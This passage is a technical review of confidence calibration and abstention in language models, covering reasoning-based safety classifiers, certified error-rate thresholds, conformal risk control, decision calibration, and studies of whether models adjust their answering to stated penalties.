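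This happens because reasoning pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, even for wrong answers. Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and read the probability at that point. In one case, a user wanted a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The model at first gave this harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe. As its reasoning turned to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, the probability rose to 99%. On average, the probability for false positives rose in the same way.

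Under a strict limit on false positives, the threshold depends almost entirely on the safe texts that score close to 1. With 1,000 safe texts, a 1% limit allows at most ten to score above the threshold. If 30 safe texts score 0.999, the threshold must be at least that high, and the filter then misses every unsafe text that scores 0.999 or less. Without reasoning, more of the wrong scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7, which is too low to affect the threshold.

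Verbalized confidence did worse than label probabilities. With QwQ-32B and a prompt that asked for both a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, average recall on the safety datasets was 30.6% from label probabilities without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Verbalized confidence gave 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. On several datasets its recall was zero, because so many texts shared the top values that no usable threshold kept false positives below 1%. The two kinds of score had an average correlation above 0.8, so strongly correlated scores can still give very different recall under a strict false-positive limit.

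The models recovered part of the loss when told to flag a text only if they were at least 90% certain. This instruction raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning on the ToxicChat dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%. Even with such prompts, the models generally did better without reasoning.

### Why the findings differ

Both studies used R1-32B, so the choice of model can't explain why reasoning helped in one and hurt in the other. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. On AIME24, a model forced to answer after 500 tokens is mostly guessing, and further reasoning turns many of those guesses into correct answers. On the safety datasets, R1-32B does as well without reasoning as with it, so reasoning corrects few errors but still makes the model more confident in those that remain.

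The exception in *Reasoning's Razor* fits this account. On CovidQA, a set of questions about medical articles, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers at its ordinary threshold. With so few false positives left, reasoning raised recall from 26.6% to 70.6% when false positives were limited to 1%. Reasoning helps when it removes errors faster than it makes the remaining errors look certain.

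The measurements also differ. Jurayj and colleagues held the threshold fixed, let the error rate vary, and compared short reasoning with long reasoning. Chegini and colleagues held the false-positive rate fixed and compared reasoning with none. The thirty AIME24 problems were too few to reveal a harm confined to the most confident 1% of wrong answers. The accuracy of released answers on AIME24 sometimes fell at high thresholds, which hints at such a harm, but the change in coverage could produce the same fall. Mei and colleagues found that more reasoning made models more confident on questions they never got right, and suggest that it reinforces mistaken reasoning. Risk-coverage curves for one model at several lengths of reasoning, on thousands of questions, would separate these effects.

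For systems that need both high accuracy and few false alarms, Chegini and colleagues tried averaging the scores obtained with and without reasoning. On the hallucination datasets, this gave QwQ-32B an accuracy of 86.0%, about the same as with reasoning alone, and a recall of 58.0% at the 1% limit, higher than with either score alone. Averaging adds little computation, because the score without reasoning takes only a single step after the model has read the text.

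## Setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

If a developer uses labelled answers to measure the error rate above each threshold, then chooses the lowest threshold that meets a target, the choice favours thresholds that did well by luck. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) used 50 competition problems to set thresholds for when Qwen3-8B should stop reasoning, then tested them on other problems from the same set. Over 40 random splits, the error rate on the new problems often exceeded the target, but it stayed below the target when they added a margin to allow for the small sample.

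Geifman and El-Yaniv built such a margin into their 2017 work on image classifiers. Their algorithm takes any confidence score and a labelled sample, and searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with a chosen probability. Wang and colleagues used a newer version to test the models they had trained with and without CalibSFT, the fine-tuning stage that spreads out a model's confidence values before reinforcement learning. Their procedure comes from Shen's *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

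### Bounding the error rate at every threshold

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect labelled questions that the model was not trained on, generate one response to each, and mark it.
2. For each of the 101 thresholds 0, 0.01, ..., 1, count the answers $n$ with at least that confidence, and the number $k$ of them that are wrong.
3. From $n$ and $k$, compute an upper bound $U$ on the true error rate at that threshold.
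4. Choose the lowest threshold whose $U$ is at or below the target, since it accepts the most answers. If there is none, the system abstains on every question.

The bound comes from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. It is the highest true error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ answers would still have probability $\delta'$, so $U$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}U^j(1-U)^{n-j} = \delta', \qquad \delta' = \frac{0.05}{101} \approx 0.0005.$$

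At any one threshold, the true error rate exceeds $U$ with probability at most $\delta'$. The probability that this happens at one or more of the 101 thresholds is therefore at most $101\delta' = 0.05$. So with probability at least 95%, all the bounds hold, including the one for the chosen threshold, even though the developer chose it after seeing the labels. The procedure uses only the counts above each threshold, so the guarantee holds however badly calibrated the scores are.

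If none of the accepted answers is wrong, the equation reduces to $(1-U)^n = \delta'$, so

$$U = 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{101}\right)^{1/n}.$$

The table gives this bound for several values of $n$, and the number of errors that a target of 10% allows.

| Accepted answers | Bound with no errors | Most errors allowed for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1% | Not achievable |
| 73 | 9.9% | 0 |
| 200 | 3.7% | 7 (3.5%) |
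| 1,000 | 0.8% | 69 (6.9%) |

Fifty correct answers out of fifty are not enough to certify an error rate of at most 10%. Even with 1,000 accepted answers, the observed error rate has to be about 3 percentage points below the target.

### Why better ranking certifies more answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 calibration questions and a developer compares two confidence scores. With the first score, 30 of the 600 most confident answers are wrong. The limit for 600 answers is 36, so the procedure certifies a coverage of at least 60%. With the second score, 60 of the top 600 are wrong. That is an error rate of exactly 10%, but the bound is higher, so the threshold has to rise. If only 200 answers remain above the new threshold, at most 7 can be wrong. Better ranking therefore leaves fewer errors among the accepted answers and allows a larger accepted group, which needs a smaller margin.

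Recalibration doesn't have this effect, because an increasing function leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Shen tested eleven models of at most 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. On ARC-Challenge, recalibration lowered the ECE of Gemma3-1B's stated confidence from 0.687 to 0.030. But the model was right only 25.5% of the time and its AUROC was 0.516, so no threshold could separate a reliable group of answers from the rest.

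With a target error rate of 20%, Shen's procedure certified a threshold for only three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of ARC questions, with an error rate of 8.1% on the test set, and 43.6% of TruthfulQA questions, with an error rate of 14.2%. Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3% of ARC questions, with an error rate of 10.8%.

With a target error rate of 10%, the procedure certified no threshold, even though Qwen2.5-14B's error rate on ARC was below 10%. This is probably because Shen used only 200 calibration questions per dataset. With 20 candidate thresholds, about the average number in that study, a threshold that accepts all 200 answers can be certified only if at most 8 are wrong, and a model with an 8.1% error rate would get about 16 wrong. With 2,400 questions, an observed error rate of 8.1% would be low enough to pass.

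### Certified coverage with and without CalibSFT

Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to Qwen3-8B after five kinds of confidence training. The table shows the share of test questions answered at the certified threshold, without and with CalibSFT, averaged over ten random splits. With a perfect ranking, every right answer would be accepted, followed by wrong ones until the error rate reached the permitted limit.

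| Method | Mathematics, 10% target | Mathematics, 20% target | General questions, 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 31.4% → 62.6% | 86.4% → 88.6% | 0% → 20.3% |
| ReDoubt | 28.8% → 66.1% | 70.2% → 88.6% | 0% → 18.0% |
| CoCA | 0% → 52.3% | 82.3% → 87.2% | 0% → 20.5% |
| DCPO | 1.6% → 33.3% | 85.5% → 87.3% | 0% → 22.8% |
| C3RL | 0% → 49.2% | 17.7% → 84.8% | 0% → 16.8% |
| Perfect ranking | 82.0% | 92.3% | 54.5% |

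CalibSFT helps most when the target error rate is low. The figures for a perfect ranking imply that the models got about 26% of the mathematics questions wrong. A system therefore has to remove only a modest number of errors to meet a 20% target, which most of the methods could already do, but many more to meet a 10% target.

These gains come mainly from better ranking. CalibSFT barely changed CoCA's average ECE on mathematics but raised its certified coverage at the 10% target from zero to 52.3%. Without CalibSFT, DCPO had the lowest ECE of the five methods but a certified coverage of only 1.6%.

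Tied confidence values can also make coverage unstable. Without CalibSFT, C3RL gave an average of 83% of its mathematics answers the same confidence value, so a threshold accepts or rejects nearly all of them together. At the 20% target, its coverage averaged 17.7%, with a standard deviation of 35.3 points. That fits coverage of about 88% on two splits and zero on the other eight, depending on how many errors fell in the calibration half.

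Wang and colleagues call the general questions "out-of-distribution" because the models were trained only on mathematics. But they set the thresholds separately for each column, using a random half of that column's questions, and tested them on the other half. The last column therefore shows what a developer can certify in a new subject after labelling questions from it. It doesn't test whether a threshold set on mathematics would work in that subject.

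### Sending doubtful questions to a stronger model

A system can pass questions it is unsure about to a more expensive model instead of abstaining. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer every question first. The system kept the answer if its confidence reached the threshold and otherwise sent the question to Qwen3.7-Flash, which got 82.58% right when it answered all the questions itself.

The aim is to lose at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that accuracy. Keeping a local answer costs accuracy only if the answer is wrong and the stronger model would have been right. It gains accuracy in the opposite case, so

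$$\text{accuracy lost} = P(\text{kept, only the stronger model right}) - P(\text{kept, only the local model right}).$$

Wang and colleagues use the same Clopper-Pearson method to bound the first probability over 102 thresholds, and they ignore the second. Their calibration half had 2,414 mathematics questions, so a tolerance of 1% allows at most 9 harmful cases. The table shows the results with and without CalibSFT.

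| Method | Questions sent on, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ | Tokens saved | Questions sent on, $\varepsilon = 2\%$ | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.0% → 60.3% | 10.1% → 17.9% | 45.9% → 39.2% | 23.3% → 36.1% |
| ReDoubt | 67.4% → 55.3% | 10.1% → 23.8% | 43.1% → 36.3% | 27.1% → 42.1% |
| CoCA | 98.7% → 71.7% | 0.6% → 17.3% | 98.7% → 51.2% | 0.6% → 33.1% |
| DCPO | 82.9% → 77.4% | 5.6% → 12.2% | 82.9% → 33.3% | 5.6% → 43.5% |

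On average, CalibSFT cut the share of questions sent to the stronger model by 12.3 percentage points at the 1% tolerance and 27.7 points at 2%. The reduction in tokens is smaller than the reduction in calls. With RLCR and CalibSFT at the 1% tolerance, for example, the system avoids 39.7% of the calls but only 17.9% of the stronger model's tokens, probably because the questions it doesn't send on are easier and would have needed less reasoning. The token figures also exclude the computation used to run Qwen3-8B on every question.

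The bound is conservative because it does not count the cases where only the local model is right. With CalibSFT, accuracy was between 82.42% and 82.81%, so almost none of the permitted loss occurred. RLCR without CalibSFT reached 83.33% at the 2% tolerance, which is higher than the accuracy from forwarding every question.

### Testing thresholds in order

Dividing the 5% among 101 thresholds loosens the bound at each one. In *COIN*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Wang, Duan and colleagues avoid the division by testing thresholds in order, from strictest to most permissive. They accept a threshold only if its bound, and the bound at every stricter threshold, meets the target.

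The procedure can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if it gets past the first such threshold in the sequence. This happens only if the bound there is too low, which has a probability of at most 5%. Only that one bound has to hold, so each can use the full 5%. With 200 accepted answers and a target of 10%, the method allows 12 errors instead of 7. Wang, Duan and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that the error rate rises as the threshold becomes more permissive, but the argument works without that assumption if the list of thresholds is fixed in advance.

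However, the list must start with a threshold that accepts enough calibration answers to be able to pass the test. At the 10% target, a threshold that accepts fewer than 29 fails even if they are all correct, and a procedure that starts there stops immediately without certifying any threshold.

Wang, Duan and colleagues tested COIN on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA with five ordinary language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared it with conformal alignment, an earlier method that also limits the share of wrong answers among those accepted. With a target error rate of 15% on CommonsenseQA, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment. With a target of 19%, it kept all of them, which is unsurprising because the model's overall error rate was 16.5%.

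Wang, Duan and colleagues also tried a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed error rate, with $\delta = 0.05$. For 200 accepted answers with no errors, it gives 8.7%, compared with 1.5% for Clopper-Pearson at the same $\delta$. Yet the looser bound often scored better on CommonsenseQA, probably because it leaves more room for chance variation. They gave a trial a score of zero whenever the error rate on its test questions exceeded the target. This can happen even when the guarantee holds, because the guarantee concerns the long-run error rate, and the error rate on a finite set of questions can be higher by chance.

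### Conformal risk control and early stopping

Conformal risk control is a related method that keeps the expected loss below a target, averaged over both the calibration data and the new question (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Some calibration sets may therefore give a threshold that is too permissive, as long as the average loss stays below the target. The Clopper-Pearson procedure instead limits the chance of getting such a threshold to 5%.

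The proof also requires that the loss on a question never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, shows that without this condition the loss can exceed the target by an arbitrary amount. The error rate among accepted answers doesn't satisfy the condition, because a stricter threshold can remove a right answer and leave the wrong ones. *LEC* (2025) uses a different method to control this error rate on average. With a target of 5% on CommonsenseQA, its average error rate for one model over 500 random splits was 4.97%, while methods based on Clopper-Pearson bounds stayed well below their targets and accepted fewer answers. An average so close to the target suggests that many individual splits exceeded it. Control on average may suit a developer who recalibrates often, but it gives less assurance to one who sets a threshold once.

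*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the name conformal risk control for a high-probability guarantee like the one in the CalibSFT tests. Its training method, reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM), takes confidence from a probe on the model's hidden states. RLCM forces the model to answer repeatedly at several points in a chain of reasoning and records how often it is right. It then adds a small term to the reward for a correct final answer. This term is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half of the forced answers were right, minus its average confidence at the other points. On five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM had an average accuracy of 61.8% and an ECE of 0.091, compared with 62.1% and 0.130 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a probe added afterwards.

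Wang, Zuo and colleagues used these scores to stop reasoning early on AMC, a set of competition problems. Following *Conformal Thinking*, they set two thresholds, so that the model stops and answers when its confidence is high enough and gives up when its confidence stays low. All the methods they compared kept errors within the target, but RLCM's accuracy followed the chosen level most closely. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used more tokens than necessary and was more accurate than the target required. RLCR's accuracy moved in steps because its written confidence takes few distinct values.

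The error rate that such a system limits may differ from the error rate among accepted answers. In *Conformal Thinking*, the upper threshold limits the share of all questions on which the model stops with high confidence and is wrong. If that share is 5% and the model stops this way on 20% of questions, a quarter of those answers are wrong. The error rates certified for CalibSFT and COIN cover only accepted answers, so a 5% target is stricter there.

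### Where the guarantee stops

All these methods assume that the calibration questions and the questions in use come from the same distribution. When Shen set thresholds for five models on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA, all five exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The guarantee also depends on the rule for marking answers. For TriviaQA, Wang, Duan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was high enough, so their error limits apply to that measure.

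Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate across accepted answers. It doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is wrong, and it is the same for an answer just above the threshold as for one with confidence 0.99. The error rate for a particular group of questions can also exceed the target. For example, if a system accepts 900 answers to easy questions, of which 5% are wrong, and 100 answers to hard questions, of which 45% are wrong, the overall error rate is 9%, which meets a 10% target. If users later ask more hard questions, so that the two groups are equally common among accepted answers, the overall error rate rises to 25%.

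In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of question groups and found that a single overall threshold broke the error limit in up to 47% of trials. They instead set a separate threshold for each group, defined by subject and difficulty, and divided the permitted probability of failure among the groups. On ARC, two of their three models then had no violations in 500 trials. However, in the main comparisons the share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with one threshold, and on the harder MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B abstained on every question.

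Separate thresholds also need more labels. Salem and colleagues exclude groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions, since a group that small can fail certification even with no errors. If a developer applied the 101-threshold procedure to five groups and divided the 5% among them, certifying a 10% error rate would take at least 88 accepted answers in each group, even if all were correct.

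## Choosing between answering and abstaining under stated costs

A limit on the error rate takes no account of what a mistake costs or what a right answer is worth. Someone who can put numbers on both doesn't need a target error rate, because the numbers determine the threshold. In the simplest version of this decision, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability $c$ of being right, giving it earns on average

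$$c - (1-c)L = (1+L)\,c - L,$$

so answering is worthwhile when

$$c \ge \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

For $L = 4$, the threshold is 0.8. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 but is right only 60% of the time. A decision-maker who trusts that confidence expects to score 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points per question, so they answer every question. They actually average 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0 points per question, when abstaining would have scored 0. If the model had reported 0.6, they would have abstained.

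A risk-coverage curve can't show this loss. In the earlier ten-answer example, squaring the confidence scores left the curve unchanged, but it changes the points a decision-maker earns. The table gives the total points for three penalties. The last column shows the most points any cutoff can earn, which is the same for both sets of scores.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold | Original scores | Squared scores | Best cutoff |
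|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

At $L = 4$, the original scores include the wrong answer ranked 4th, and the penalty for it is larger than the total reward for the three right answers ranked above it. The squared scores are too low on average, but they do better at this penalty because they exclude that answer. At the other two penalties, they do worse because they exclude right answers.

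### One score, many decision-makers

A miscalibrated score leads to a bad decision only if the threshold lies between the reported confidence and the true chance of being right. The model that reports 0.9 and is right 60% of the time therefore harms decision-makers whose penalty is between 1.5 and 9. With a penalty of 1, answering is the right choice anyway, and with a penalty of 20, even the inflated score is too low to justify answering.

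Developers rarely know what penalty each user faces, so researchers test a range. To compare results across penalties, they can divide the points by $1+L$. A right answer then earns $1-\tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores short factual answers on this scale. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

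Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a familiar result. A decision-maker answers whenever $\tau$ is below the confidence $c$, so an answer with correctness $z$ earns

$$\int_0^c (z - \tau)\,d\tau = zc - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z - (c-z)^2\bigr].$$

This is half the RLCR reward that Damani and colleagues used in training. Averaged over questions, it is half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score. The Brier score therefore summarizes results for decision-makers whose thresholds are evenly spread. Half of them have a penalty below 1, and only a tenth have a penalty above 9. A good Brier score is thus weak evidence for someone who loses 50 times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

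### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, extend this idea to decisions with other actions and costs. They consider a classifier that gives a probability to each possible label, and a decision-maker who chooses an action from those probabilities. Let $\hat{p}(X)$ be the predicted probabilities for case $X$, $\ell(y, a)$ the loss from action $a$ when the true label is $y$, and $\delta$ the rule for choosing an action. The predictions are decision calibrated for a family of losses if

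$$E\bigl[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}(X)))\bigr] = E\bigl[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}(X)))\bigr]$$

for every loss in the family and every rule that is optimal for some loss in it. Here $\hat{Y}$ is a label drawn from the predicted probabilities and $Y$ is the true label. The left side is the average loss that a decision-maker can calculate in advance, and the right side is the loss that actually follows. For the model that always reports 0.9, with $L = 4$, the left side is −0.5 (a gain) and the right side is 1.0.

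Decision-makers whose loss function is in the family know their average loss in advance, and they can't reduce it by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the family, such as acting as if the penalty were 9 instead of 4.

Zhao and colleagues prove that calibration of the top label's confidence is equivalent to decision calibration for the family of loss functions in which a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and "I don't know" has a loss of $\beta$, between 0 and 1. Answering is better when $1 - c$ is below $\beta$, so a penalty of $L$ corresponds to $\beta = 1/(1+L)$, which is 0.2 for $L = 4$. Ordinary calibration is therefore exactly what people need to choose between answering and abstaining, whatever their penalty.

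Calibrating only the confidence in the top answer isn't enough when some wrong answers are worse than others. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that sees predicted probabilities for seven skin conditions and must decide whether to treat. A calibrated 0.7 for a harmless mole gives no information about how much of the remaining 0.3 belongs to melanoma. The data needed to calibrate the full set of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of labels, but they show that far less is enough if decision-makers choose among a limited number of actions. Their algorithm searches for the division of predictions into groups, one per action, with the largest average gaps between predicted and actual labels. It then shifts the predictions to close those gaps and repeats. On a dataset of skin-lesion images, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the predicted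 loss before this recalibration and almost equal to it afterwards.

*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with only two actions. Decision calibration also doesn't guarantee useful predictions, since even the flat model satisfies it for answering and abstaining.

### RiskEval: letting the model decide

In all these examples, an outside rule compares the model's confidence with a threshold. Another test states the penalty in the prompt and lets the model choose whether to answer. A model with perfectly calibrated confidence could still fail this test by ignoring the penalty.

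Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran this test under the name RiskEval. They tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100, which correspond to thresholds from 0.09 to 0.99. They used every question in GPQA Diamond, 128 from GSM8K and 128 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from dozens of fields. They told the models the scoring rule but not the threshold, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence. One language model extracted the decision and the confidence from each response, and another marked the answer.

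They measured bad choices by regret, the expected points lost compared with the better choice. A model that answers when its confidence $c$ is below $\tau$ expects to lose $L - (1+L)c$, which equals $(1+L)(\tau - c)$. A model that abstains when $c$ is above $\tau$ gives up $(1+L)(c - \tau)$. Dividing by $1+L$ gives the normalized regret,

$$\bar{\mathcal{R}} = |c - \tau| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the model made the worse choice}].$$

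With $L = 4$, a model that answers at a confidence of 0.6 has a regret of 1 point, or 0.2 after normalization.

Abstention rates stayed close to zero at every penalty. Stated confidence hardly changed either, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right. The table gives averages on HLE for penalties of 10 or more. "Consistent choices" is the share of decisions that matched the best choice given the model's own confidence. The last two columns give average points divided by $1+L$, first for the model's own decisions and then for an outside rule applied to the same confidence scores.

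| Model | Average confidence | Consistent choices | Normalized regret | Own choice | Outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.847 | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 26% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 15% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
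| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.772 | 27% | 0.135 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 18% | 0.097 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.875 | 37% | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.761 | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.935 | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The outside rule improved every score, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that the models have useful confidence but don't act on it. However, every score stayed below zero, so abstaining on every question would have beaten the rule. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its confidence was so low that the rule rejected nearly all its answers. The HLE results show that the models answered far too often, but are weak evidence that confidence could identify the answers worth giving. On GPQA Diamond at the same penalties, the rule raised three models' scores above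 zero, by at most 0.007.

Regret can also make an overconfident model look good, because the formula uses the model's stated confidence instead of its true chance of being right. Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lowest regret of the ten but still lost 0.790 per question. Its ECE was 0.816, so it was probably right only about 12% of the time. The model that reports 0.9 and is right 60% of the time also has no regret at $L = 4$, although it loses a point per question.

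The prompt may have discouraged abstention, since it told the models to "provide your best answer" right after the scoring rule. A second version also told them to abstain if they weren't confident enough, which changed almost nothing, but it kept the request for a best answer.

### Larger models do respond to the stakes

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, got a different result with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, but their prompt expressed each penalty as a credit for abstaining. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $\tau$. Subtracting $\tau$ from each score and dividing by $1-\tau$ gives 1 for a right answer, $-L$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the best choice is the same as under a stated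 penalty of $L$.

All four models abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering.

A credit of 75% gives the model the threshold directly, whereas a model in RiskEval has to work it out from a penalty of 3. This probably doesn't explain the different results, because a small check that used penalties instead of credits gave similar scores. The choice of models is a more likely explanation, since RiskEval mostly used smaller or cheaper ones. The request for a best answer may also have mattered.

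A model can also use its confidence to decide when to abstain but not adjust to the penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. It fitted a logistic regression that predicts abstention from confidence and difficulty, and calculated the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. This implicit threshold may stay the same when the stakes change.

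The way a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several such results. Ling and colleagues found that adding an "Unknown" option inflated abstention on true-or-false questions, and Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. In an earlier multiple-choice experiment, leading models refused more often as the penalty grew but didn't maximize their expected reward. They chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value.

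### I-CALM: changing the choice by prompting

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the model's own choice with a three-part prompt. It contains a request for a confidence score; payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"; and five principles, such as always telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering is better when $c - (1-c) \ge 0.4$, so the threshold is 0.7.

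A model can lower its error rate just by refusing more questions. To find out whether the refusals were well chosen, the researchers asked for a best guess after each abstention and marked it. They then calculated

$$J = P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{right}),$$

which is 1 if the model withholds exactly its wrong answers and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to correctness.

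The table compares I-CALM with two alternatives on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. The first is a prompt that only tells the model to write "I don't know" when it is uncertain. The second is an external rule that ranks answers by verbalized confidence, with a cutoff chosen to give the same coverage as I-CALM.

| Model | Method | Questions answered | Error rate among them | $J$ |
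|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" instruction | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.345 |
| | Outside rule | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.482 |
| | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.444 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | "I don't know" instruction | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.306 |
| | Outside rule | 70.6% | 33.0% | 0.328 |
| | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.380 |
| Llama-3-8B | "I don't know" instruction | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.006 |
| | Outside rule | 44.7% | 57.1% | 0.275 |
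| | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.490 |

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves $J$ by 28.7% on average over the outside rule. Most of this gain comes from Llama-3-8B, where $J$ rose by 78%. It rose by 16% for Gemini and fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini, so the benefit of letting the model choose whether to answer varies widely between models.

With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and had an error rate of 36%. Removing the payoffs raised these figures to 76% and 43%. Without the request for confidence, the model answered only 25% of the questions, and $J$ fell to 0.30. Without the principles, it answered 68% with an error rate of 42%.

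But GPT-5 mini wasn't calculating expected points. In a test apparently run without the principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moved the confidence threshold for answering from 0.70 to 0.99, yet the error rate among its answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 should have stopped it from answering, since a right answer still earned only 1. The error rate fell to 28.5%, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it had right. It responded more to a higher reward for abstaining than to a higher penalty for mistakes, which agrees with RiskEval.

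### Training for one penalty or many

A developer can also put the penalty into the training reward. *TIAR* (2026) analyses the reward used by an earlier method, TruthRL, which gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If $p$ is the share of attempts at a question that succeed, answering earns $2p - 1$ on average, which is less than the 0 for abstaining whenever $p$ is below 50%. *TIAR* proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on the question and ranges from 1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds.

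Training one model to adapt to many penalties is harder. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Wu and colleagues trained a model with the threshold in its prompt, but its decisions remained insensitive to it. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained on varying penalties responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, beat a threshold applied outside the model when the penalty was high. For a developer whose users need different penalties, applying an outside rule to a calibrated score is therefore more practical than training a separate model for each penalty.

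Training a model to abstain may also change its answers, and a comparison with an outside abstention rule should separate the two effects. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* does this by tracking each original answer. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong before training. After training, it abstains on 300 questions, 240 of which it originally got wrong. Among the other 700, it corrects 20 more answers than it makes wrong, which leaves 140 errors, or 20%. With the same abstentions but no changed answers, there would have been 160 errors, or 23%.

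### Questions that have no answer

All these tests use questions with a known answer. If a question can't be answered, every definite answer is wrong, so abstaining is better whenever the penalty is above zero. One such question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't stated.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack essential information or rest on a false premise, while others have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. A response counted as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty, or pointed out the problem. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

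Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, s1.1-32B and a Llama 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. After reasoning training, the models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where this training raises accuracy. Some of the questions were GSM8K problems with everything before the final question removed, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the problem they had made up.

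The RLVR stage also reduced abstention in Tülu 3, a series of models released after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding definite correct answers biases models against admitting uncertainty. When they raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but it abstained about as often on the altered GSM8K problems and less often on another set of unanswerable math problems. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

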